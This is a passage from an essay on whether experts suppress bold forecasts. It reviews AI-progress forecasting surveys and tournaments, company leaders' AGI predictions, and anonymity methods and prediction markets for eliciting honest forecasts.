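Since 2022, researchers have asked hundreds of experts to estimate the probability of specific achievements in artificial intelligence (AI), and AI has advanced so quickly that some of the outcomes are already known. Most of the experts were too cautious. They recorded their estimates, and often their reasons, in advance, so we know more about their thinking than about the thinking behind most older technology forecasts.

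### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general. The other 89 were superforecasters, generalists who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions about world politics. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

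Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the procedure in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then revised their forecasts in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, again in mixed teams, and finally after seeing other teams' forecasts. The institute set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and scored the short-range questions with a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest forecasts. It could not pay people this way for forecasts about 2100.

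By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI results that had since occurred. Three were scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was AI systems' gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

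| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four events had been unrelated, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' forecasts about 1 in 500. But better language models led to all four, so the results are more like one surprise. One surprise is weak evidence against a forecast of 10%, though the superforecasters' 2.3% is harder to defend.

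By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. People who were generally afraid to predict rapid technical change would not have made these forecasts.

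Reputation could still explain both errors if optimism about clean energy was respectable in 2022 and optimism about AI was not. But the superforecasters, most of whom had no career in AI to protect, underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. The institute also published its results by group, so the public didn't learn who had made which forecast. It is unclear whether teammates knew each other's real names. If they didn't, fear of public embarrassment can't be the whole explanation. Even if they did, a participant who privately expected a gold medal by 2025 would have had to give up some of her expected bonus to hide that forecast from a few dozen people.

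A habit of expecting little change is a more likely explanation. Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Superforecasters had earned their reputations on similar questions, and someone who has learned from such questions that dramatic change is rare will sincerely give it a low probability.

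### The expert panel and the Millennium Prize

The same institute now runs a larger and more regular survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who have answered questions about AI every month since June 2025. They include leading computer scientists and economists, technical staff at AI companies, and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

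The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered prizes since 2000 for solving seven mathematics problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), which covers answers from August and September of that year, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving another, or substantially helping to solve it, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

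In September 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution after about 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

The median doesn't show how widely the experts disagreed. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. So dozens of experts were willing to make a bold forecast in the survey.

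The experts' written explanations suggest that most of the low forecasts were sincere. Many pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. One wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this sort of creative mathematics "at all". Others noted that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which they thought made an award by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible however good the technology became. Their forecasts may reflect this waiting period more than doubts about AI. Experts hiding bolder views could have given the same reasons, but it would be odd for so many to invent such specific ones.

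Metaculus (2024), where people can forecast under a username, asked a stricter question that required the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result. At one point, its forecasters gave this about a 26% chance of happening before 2030, with a median date of December 2035. Their forecast was somewhat bolder than the panel's 20% for an easier achievement, but only 17 people had answered.

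### Updates from the panel

The panel's forecasts of computer programming went out of date even faster. In November and December 2025, panellists predicted the best score AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached the 2030 figure of 33%. A reader of the report pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so a little luck could have changed the score a lot.

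In April and May 2026, the panel repeated one of its first questions, in which panellists rate on a ten-point scale how important AI will be to society by 2040. Credit cards are a 7 on this scale, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. In nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people changed their answers by less than a point, and 11% lowered them by more than a point.

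The same survey asked experts to forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI systems could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks this figure. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a model from the AI company Anthropic had reached 3.1 hours.

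Honest forecasters who expect to raise their forecast next year should raise it now, so they should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. The repeated underestimates therefore suggest that the experts were reacting too slowly to the evidence, much as energy forecasters did with solar power. Slow reactions can come from stubborn beliefs or from a reluctance to publish a large revision. The superforecasters' larger revision fits stubborn beliefs better, because they had started lower and had less of an earlier public position on AI to defend than many of the experts, if they had one at all.

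Even after these updates, the panel's long-range forecasts were moderate. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an affordable system that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all of their non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if this happened, a median date of 2050. Together these answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2050.

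### A dispute about wording

Another of the panel's questions caused an argument about what the experts had said. The organisers described three scenarios for 2030, including a "slow" one, in which AI is a capable assistant, and a "rapid" one, in which it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. They asked each expert what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. When Murphy and colleagues published the results in November 2025, they wrote that the average expert thought there was "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

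Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. She expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't, because people judge the same facts differently. The average share she expects is 26% (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10), but the most likely share is 10%. She could honestly give either answer, though neither matches her 20% estimate.

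The confusion matters most for tail scenarios. A colleague who thinks rapid progress is 2% likely would expect an average share of about 12%, six times her probability. A reader who mistook the 12% for her own probability would think she had made an extreme forecast.

The organisers asked the question this way because nobody can objectively measure whether the world matches a page of description, but the panel can vote in 2030, and the organisers can then score the predictions. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting another group's forecasts, uses a similar idea. One author at first defended the original wording. By 2 December 2025, however, the institute had changed the paper to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

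Critics also complained that the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress and that the survey had no option for stagnation. The author replied that "best match" also covered slower outcomes, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Experts who disagree that much about what existing systems can do can give the same answer and mean very different things.

Asking experts to predict how many of their colleagues will see rapid progress can help reveal suppressed forecasts, because an expert can give a high number without admitting that she expects rapid progress herself. But if she thinks her colleagues will be slow to acknowledge it, her answer will understate how likely she thinks it is.

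### Economists and AI researchers

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used the same three scenarios but collected each respondent's own probabilities. On average, economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Even the moderate scenario includes self-driving taxis that can go anywhere a person can drive, and AI that can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days.

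The median economist forecast growth in American output of about 2.5% a year, modestly above the 2% typical of official and private forecasts. Economists explained that firms take time to adopt new technology, the population is ageing, and earlier general-purpose technologies had spread slowly. If they had been afraid to make strange predictions about AI, they would probably have started by giving low odds to the moderate and rapid scenarios.

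The scenarios also let economists discuss extremes safely, because they could answer without claiming that a scenario would happen. When Karger and colleagues asked what would happen if progress was rapid, economists predicted growth of 3.5% and said that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Their answers varied much more than their ordinary forecasts did.

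The largest survey of AI researchers shows how much answers can depend on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports the views of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey dates from October 2023, so its forecasts are now three years old. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Others in the same survey, who were asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave a 50% chance by 2116.

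These two achievements are nearly the same, but their forecast dates are 69 years apart. The question format also had a large effect. Some respondents saw specific years and gave the probability that machines would outperform people at every task by each one. Their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Others saw probabilities and gave years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. If fear of ridicule led researchers to add five years to their forecasts, comparing surveys that used different questions would not reveal it.

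When Grace and colleagues asked the same questions in the summer of 2022, the forecast date for machines being able to do every task was 2060. That date moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and prominent researchers signed public letters about the dangers of AI. Researchers may have changed their minds, or they may have become less embarrassed to say what they already thought. The forecasts for individual tasks slightly support the second explanation, because they moved only one year closer on average. If evidence alone had changed researchers' minds, one might expect those forecasts to have moved more. But distant dates shift further than near ones when people raise their estimate of the speed of progress. The 2023 survey also covered more conferences than the 2022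 one, although researchers from the old and new conferences gave similar answers.

### Leaders of AI companies

The people who run AI companies make much bolder forecasts under their own names. Murphy and colleagues summarise them as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. The following month, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at a provisional 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. These forecasts define AGI differently, but this can hardly account for the whole gap.

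Company leaders have an obvious motive to exaggerate. A forecast of imminent AGI can attract investors, customers and talented staff. As in the publicity model, a company that misses a date may lose little, at least if its products are still improving.

Employees of AI companies seem more moderate than their leaders. Karger and colleagues surveyed five groups, including staff at AI companies, and the median respondent in each group forecast growth of 2.5%. By contrast, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. On the expert panel, people who worked in industry also gave much the same answers as academics. This could mean that leaders' public forecasts are more extreme than their beliefs. But people who believe that AGI is near are also more likely to found an AI company, and leaders may know more than most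 of their staff about unreleased systems.

The outcome of one of these forecasts is now known. In January 2025, Hassabis said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and expected to finish in a year or a year and a half. Panellists who gave high forecasts often cited this as evidence, while those who gave low ones ignored it or dismissed it as a corporate announcement. A rival company solved the problem 20 months later. Hassabis was in a position to know, and the panellists who discounted his statement entirely made worse forecasts, though it was sensible to be suspicious of his motives.

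Some apparent forecasts by company leaders are expressions of hope. Murphy and colleagues list Amodei among leaders who forecast dramatic economic growth by the 2030s, but in the passage they quote, he calls 20% annual growth in developing countries "a dream scenario—perhaps a goal to aim for". If that growth hasn't happened by 2035, a sceptic would be wrong to count the passage as a failed prediction.

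### Stigma and alarm

Some AI researchers remember a penalty for taking AGI seriously. Legg told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put people on the lunatic fringe, and that he still met a lot of eye-rolling at conferences when he helped to found DeepMind in 2010. His account is plausible, but he had become very successful by then, and he had stated his views in public all along. The best evidence of suppression would come from people who agreed with him but kept quiet, and they are much harder to identify.

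Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI methods, is a better-known case. When he left Google in May 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. His statement is direct testimony that an employer's interests can restrain an expert. However, he also told the New York Times that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, so his public forecast changed largely because his belief had changed.

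Some critics make the opposite accusation, that people benefit from raising alarm about AI. In October 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction to obtain regulations that would hurt their competitors. Critics make a related charge against AI safety researchers, whose jobs and grants depend on people believing the danger is serious. The expert panel and the economists' study both received funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also funds a great deal of research on AI risk.

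The 2022 tournament provides some evidence on the charge that experts exaggerate risks because their funding depends on it. AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Experts on nuclear weapons gave a 0.5% chance of nuclear extinction, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.07%. If experts do exaggerate for funding, the practice isn't limited to AI. But both groups put the chance of extinction from asteroids and other natural causes at about 0.004%. Karger thought they agreed because the historical record gives everyone the same starting point.

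People who already fear a danger are also more likely to choose to study it, which would produce the same gap without any dishonesty. In the tournament's survey, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which many people consider extinction risks a priority. Half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed for four months may have been unusually concerned. Karger says that the experts were volunteers, not a random sample.

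The AI experts underestimated AI's progress, though by less than the superforecasters did. If they had been exaggerating to cause alarm, one might have expected them to overestimate it, since faster progress makes the danger seem closer. Their record on AI progress doesn't show that their extinction forecasts were right. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their views on any of the long-run risks.

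Experts state high risks when surveys ask for them. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a survey in May and June of that year, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was rapid, and a 2% chance if it was slow. Any stigma attached to such forecasts was evidently not strong enough to keep them out of surveys, but it may still keep them out of lectures and grant applications. A researcher could test this by comparing what the same people say in surveys and in those other settings.

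The format of the question is again a reason to treat the exact figures with caution. When the institute's researchers asked members of the public for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds of one in some number, and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The format probably affected experts less, because they are more used to probabilities and had often thought about the subject before, but nobody knows how much less.

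Much of the disagreement looks sincere. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely moved either side, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that by the end the two groups understood each other's arguments but had hardly converged.

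The two groups' long-run forecasts were closer than their headline forecasts. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group put the chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The sceptics seem to have believed that the danger was real but a long way off, since people suppressing their fears to look respectable would be unlikely to give a figure as high as 30%.

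## Tests of anonymous elicitation

An expert who withholds a forecast is usually worried about a particular audience. A young researcher may worry about senior colleagues who review grant applications, a company scientist about her employer, and a government adviser about the newspapers. Anonymous elicitation means collecting forecasts so that the people a forecaster is worried about can't trace her answers to her. Thomson Reuters fell short of this because it hid analysts' names from strangers but not from their employers, and so did the Federal Reserve, whose committee members always had to speak in front of one another.

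### Confidential surveys

In a confidential survey, the organisers know who gave each answer but promise not to tell anyone. This protects an expert from her employer and the public, but not from the organisers, who may be leading figures in her field. In a fully anonymous survey, even the organisers don't know who gave each answer, so they can't stop anyone from answering twice or compare a person's private forecast with her public one.

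Neither kind of survey reveals much if respondents copy published numbers, as most of the European Central Bank's forecasters did. Organisers therefore do better to ask for something that few experts publish, such as the probability of a depression.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of a committee without holding a meeting. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, and only the organisers know who said what. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers, usually the median and the range of the middle half, and the experts answer again. According to *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), organisers may also pass on people's reasons, and may repeat the process until the answers stop changing.

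Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, tested the Delphi procedure at RAND. Two groups of graduate students, ten students in all, answered 20 factual questions, half by discussion and half by anonymous rounds. The anonymous rounds gave the more accurate answer on 13 questions and discussion on seven. If the two methods were equally accurate, anonymous rounds would do at least that well about 13% of the time by chance. Dalkey also cites a stronger result by Campbell, whose students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them, and groups that used any method they liked were more accurate on two.

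These experiments tested whether anonymous rounds produce more accurate answers than discussion. They are poor tests of candour, because a student has no reason to hide her estimate of the number of telephones in Africa, one of Dalkey's questions. They also changed several things at once, so any gain in accuracy may not be due to anonymity.

### The pull of feedback

Delphi organisers hide names partly to reduce pressure to conform, but the feedback can create some pressure too. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that answers usually converged strongly over successive rounds. In experiments that RAND ran in 1968 and he reported in 1969, the group median became more accurate more often than not, but the improvement was small compared with the narrowing of opinion. How far people moved depended on their distance from the truth as well as from the median, so they weren't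 simply conforming. But when other experimenters gave panels a false group answer, most participants moved towards that too.

Suppose ten economists estimate the chance of a depression. Eight say 2%, one says 5% and one says 20%. The organisers report a median of 2%, and the economist who said 20% cuts her forecast to 10%. She may have learned something, since nine colleagues with much the same data are less worried. Or she may dislike being the odd one out even when nobody knows who she is, like the more cautious business students in Christoffersen and Stæhr's experiment. The organisers can't tell which reason made her revise, so anyone looking for suppressed forecasts should study the answers given before the feedback.

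A Delphi panel that publishes only its median can hide a tail forecast as effectively as a nervous expert can. Although Dalkey argued that a statistical summary ensures that every member's opinion counts in the final answer, the median in this example would be 2% whether the most worried economist said 3% or 90%.

Giving panelists relevant evidence seems to improve accuracy more than giving them additional statistics. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, found that answers became significantly more accurate when the feedback included a relevant fact, but not when it included individual percentiles. Larger panels don't necessarily help. In an experiment by Bolger and colleagues, group size affected how likely people were to change their forecasts, but not how much the changes improved them. Participants also don't always converge. Those who disagreed about AI risk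 in the 2022 tournament barely changed their forecasts in four months.

### Randomised response

Some experts won't trust any promise of confidentiality, but randomised response protects them even from someone who sees their answers. *Conducting Truthful Surveys, Cheaply* (2012) traces the method to Warner, who proposed it in 1965 for questions that carry a stigma.

Suppose organisers ask 1,000 experts whether a depression next year is at least 10% likely. Each expert tosses a coin in private, says "yes" whatever she believes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 580 say "yes", about 500 of them will have tossed heads. The other 80 come from the roughly 500 who tossed tails, so about 16% of the experts believe a depression is at least 10% likely.

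An expert who says "yes" can always attribute her answer to the coin. Her answer raises the chance that she holds the view from 16% to about 28%, but it doesn't prove that she does. A "no" reveals that she doesn't hold the view, which is harmless if only the alarming answer carries a penalty.

The coin makes the estimate much less precise. The 16% has a margin of error of about 6 points, while honest answers to a direct question would have a margin of about 2 points. The organisers would need roughly 7,250 experts to get the same 2-point margin with the coin. With 100 experts, the margin is about 19 points, and the organisers couldn't tell 16% from zero. Even 1,000 experts are too few if only 2% hold the view, and extreme forecasts are often that rare.

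Respondents also have to follow the rules. An economist who tosses heads may refuse to say "yes" to a forecast she considers absurd. If one in twenty of those who toss heads refuses, the estimate falls from 16% to 11%.

A list experiment does not need a coin. The organisers show a random half of the experts four ordinary statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus the statement about a depression. If the first half agree with 2.10 statements on average and the second half with 2.26, about 16% of experts accept the extra one. The instructions are easier to follow, but the estimate is even less precise. With 500 experts in each half and a standard deviation of one statement, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. An expert who agrees with all five statements also reveals that she accepts the one about a depression.

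### Bayesian truth serum

Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards people for answering honestly when nobody can check their answers. It does not itself make answers anonymous, but organisers can add it to an anonymous survey. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. She earns points for an accurate prediction, and more points if her own answer is more common than people predicted.

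An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share (a geometric average). Suppose experts predict on average that 10% of them will call a depression at least 10% likely, and 16% do. Each expert who said "yes" then scores ln(16/10), or 0.47, and each who said "no" scores ln(84/90), or −0.07.

Honest answers can earn higher scores because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen alarming data will suspect that some of her colleagues have seen it too. The table shows the scores that two experts would expect if both thought the average prediction would be 10%.

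| Expert's real view | Share she expects to say "yes" | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A depression is at least 10% likely | 20% | +0.69 | −0.12 |
| It is less likely than that | 9% | −0.11 | +0.01 |

Each expert does better by telling the truth, as long as she expects everyone else to be truthful. This condition is a serious limitation where suppression is common. If the alarmed expert thinks most people who share her view will hide it, she may expect only 5% to say "yes". With the same average prediction, a truthful answer would then score −0.69, and she would do better to hide her view too.

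### Trials of the truth serum

The best-known use of the method was a 2012 survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec, in which more than 2,000 American psychologists said anonymously whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices. The researchers told one group that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by the truth serum, and promised the other group a donation without that condition.

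The first group admitted more. In that group, 22.5% said they had stopped collecting data early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% in the other group, and 35% said they had reported an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it, compared with 27%. Admissions of falsifying data were also higher, at 1.7% compared with 0.6%, but that difference could be chance, and admission rates for several other practices barely differed. If the extra admissions were true, anonymity alone had not been enough to get honest answers.

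It is less clear that the scoring caused the increase. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the psychologists received a link to Prelec's paper and an assurance that the system rewarded truth. They may have responded to the assurance alone. He calls this the "intimidation method" and notes that it would work just as well if nobody calculated a score. He also objects that the truth serum rewards honesty only if other people are honest, yet the researchers expected lies, since they asked how many offenders would deny the practice.

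Asking experts what share of colleagues with an extreme forecast would admit to it could also help estimate how many hold one. If 8% of experts admit to an extreme forecast, and the panel thinks only half of those who hold it would admit it, the implied share is 16%. This relies on experts accurately guessing how much their colleagues suppress, which they may not be able to do.

Other trials of the assurance have had mixed results. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) found that it made people more honest about coin tosses and dice rolls when they could earn money by lying. Lehmann describes an experiment by Barrage and Lee in which 81% of students said they would vote to donate to a good cause, but only 40% did so when the vote was real. The assurance lowered the hypothetical figure to 66%. It worked only on women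 and on inexperienced participants, so it may not work on a panel of senior, mostly male experts.

In a more recent trial, *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten unpopular statements, such as that some groups of people are simply inferior to others. They had predicted that the truth serum would increase agreement, but the average score was about 23 out of 50 with it and 25 without it. Neville and Williams acknowledge that they may have misjudged which answers people found embarrassing. Another possible explanation is that participants became more careful about how they looked when they heard that an algorithm was checking their honesty. An expert who hears that a formula will test her truthfulness could likewise become more guarded.

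### Trials on tail forecasts

A truth serum is well suited to tail scenarios, because ordinary rewards for accuracy can fail. In Lehmann's example, a manager asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. A bankrupt firm won't pay, so the employee should say zero whatever she believes. Rewards for forecasting a global catastrophe have the same problem. A truth serum compares people's answers with one another, so the organisers can pay at once.

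In the closest trial that Lehmann reviews, a 2019 survey by Zhou and colleagues (not the Zhou who tested MBA students), experts forecast energy prices many years ahead. The scores were erratic. An expert would have earned a high score for predicting that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11% to 25%, or by 51% or more, but would have lost points for predicting a rise of 26% to 50%. Experts would seem to have little reason to trust such a system with an unusual forecast.

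Atanasov and colleagues (2025) asked forecasters to estimate the chances of unlikely events and rewarded some of them for being close to a combination of other people's forecasts. These forecasters were more accurate than those without an incentive, and about as accurate as those rewarded according to what happened. But this reward could encourage suppression, because an expert who expects the others to average 3% but still believes 20% would expect to earn the most by reporting 3%.

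Neither trial tested whether experts state higher probabilities for tail scenarios when their anonymity is better protected. There doesn't seem to have been a notable trial of randomised response or list experiments on such forecasts either. A simple test would be to tell a random half of a panel that their names will appear beside their answers, then ask the whole panel to estimate the probability of the same disaster.

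### Costs of anonymity

Anonymity is weakest in small fields. If a report on ice sheets mentions that one of 14 respondents, a modeller at a European university, expects sea levels to rise 3 metres, her colleagues will probably know who she is. The organisers can leave out such details, but readers then know less about who answered. Randomised response would protect her, but it is useless with 14 people. The most protective methods need the largest panels, which is a problem because the experts who most need anonymity often work in fields with a few dozen people.

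Careless and mischievous answers distort forecasts of rare events more than other forecasts. If 50 experts give a catastrophe a 2% chance and one gives it 100% as a joke, the average nearly doubles, to 3.9%. Using the median removes the effect of the joke, but also the effect of any sincere forecast that is just as high. People may also make less effort when they are one of many. Bolger and colleagues cite research in which members of groups contributed less as the groups grew larger and more dispersed.

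Anonymity also lets panellists skew their forecasts to influence policy without anyone noticing. A scientist whose grants depend on alarm about a risk can overstate it, and a consultant to the industry can understate it, without having to defend the forecast or have it on record. Organisers who know the panellists' names can check for conflicts of interest, which is a reason to prefer a confidential survey to a fully anonymous one when the experts trust the organisers.

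Anonymity also makes it harder for the public to question forecasters. A minister who reads that experts on average give an epidemic a 10% chance can't ask them what they have seen or what would change their minds. Organisers can publish the panel's reasons without names so that others can at least check the arguments. But someone will eventually have to explain the forecast to a parliamentary committee, and if she says she believes it, she takes on the reputational risk that the panel avoided by staying anonymous.

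## Tests of prediction markets and scored tournaments

Anonymous panels protect experts from embarrassment but don't usually pay them for being right. Prediction markets and scored tournaments do, so an expert with an unpopular view can profit from revealing it. Her profit depends on the payment rules, and several common rules give her almost no reason to reveal what she thinks about an unlikely event.

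### From bets to probabilities

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract on a recession next year costs 10 cents. An economist who thinks a recession is 15% likely expects to make 5 cents on each contract, so she buys. A colleague who thinks it is 5% likely would instead pay 90 cents for a contract that pays $1 if there is no recession. Her trade pushes the price of the recession contract up, and her colleague's pushes it down. If the price stabilizes at 10 cents, people usually read this as a 10% chance of a recession.

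Several contracts together can give probabilities for a range of outcomes. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, give an example from Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange. In July 2025, a contract that would pay out if the Federal Reserve's interest rate was above 4% after its December meeting cost 40 cents, and one for a rate above 4.25% cost 22 cents. The difference implies an 18% chance that the rate would be above 4% but no higher than 4.25%.

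An economist needs no reputation to trade in a prediction market, because the exchange pays her if she is right, whether or not her colleagues agree with her. She can also expect to earn more when other traders doubt her forecast. If she is right that a recession is 15% likely, a contract that pays $1 in a recession has an expected return of 50% when it costs 10 cents and 650% when it costs 2 cents. At a conference, the risk to her reputation would grow the further her forecast was from everyone else's.

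### Bad news inside companies

Companies have set up prediction markets partly because employees may believe that managers punish people who bring bad news. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and "Firm X", which their 2013 draft identifies as Koch Industries, a basic materials company. The prizes were small. Google's were worth $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter, and Koch offered its best traders only publicity.

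The markets forecast better than the companies' own experts, with mean squared errors about a quarter lower at Ford and Google and 8–9% lower at Koch. Ford's experts were the most serious competition, because the company planned production around their weekly sales forecasts. But there were only 78 forecasts to compare, and the difference could be due to chance. At Google and Koch, the experts were employees whom the organisers had asked to divide the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges, and they may have made less effort.

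Few employees would be afraid to predict weak weekly sales of pickup trucks, but predicting that a colleague's project will be late is more awkward. Google's markets were much too optimistic about whether projects would finish on time. The draft's estimates imply that projects to which the market assigned a 50% chance of finishing on time did so only about a quarter of the time.

People who worked on a project, and their friends, were more likely to bet on its success. They may have wanted to impress managers, since Google showed the prices on its internal home page, or they may have been overconfident. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found some signs of sincere optimism. Newly hired employees were unusually hopeful, and the day after a 2% rise in Google's share price, contracts on good outcomes cost 3 to 4 cents more than usual. Employees who only wanted to flatter their managers would have had little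 reason to do so more after the share price rose.

The optimism had also essentially disappeared by the end of the sample in 2007. Traders with a record of success tended to bet against it and made money. Colleagues' optimism, which makes bad news harder to raise in a meeting, made betting on bad news in the market more profitable.

Google's managers paid attention to the prices. For six quarters, the company had failed to hire a senior executive for a new project, and employees had bet heavily that it would fail. A senior manager told a company-wide meeting, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Google changed its plans and filled the post the next quarter.

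Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. The managers may have had good reasons, such as keeping sensitive information from employees who could trade the company's shares. Still, a market that protects individual employees from blame for bad news is not much use if managers can close it.

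### Kalshi and professional economists

Diercks and colleagues compared Kalshi's prices since 2022 with professional forecasts. On the day of each inflation release, the median forecast from Kalshi missed the headline figure by 0.063 percentage points on average, and the consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg missed it by 0.081. The two did not differ significantly in accuracy for unemployment or core inflation, which excludes food and energy. About five months before a Federal Reserve meeting, Kalshi's interest rate forecasts were about as accurate as those from the New York Fed's survey of market professionals.

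Traders who could bet without being publicly named only barely beat economists' central forecasts. If concern for reputation had badly distorted those forecasts, the traders should have beaten them easily. Traders can read the economists' forecasts before betting, so the two aren't independent, but any such distortion can't be making these routine forecasts much less accurate.

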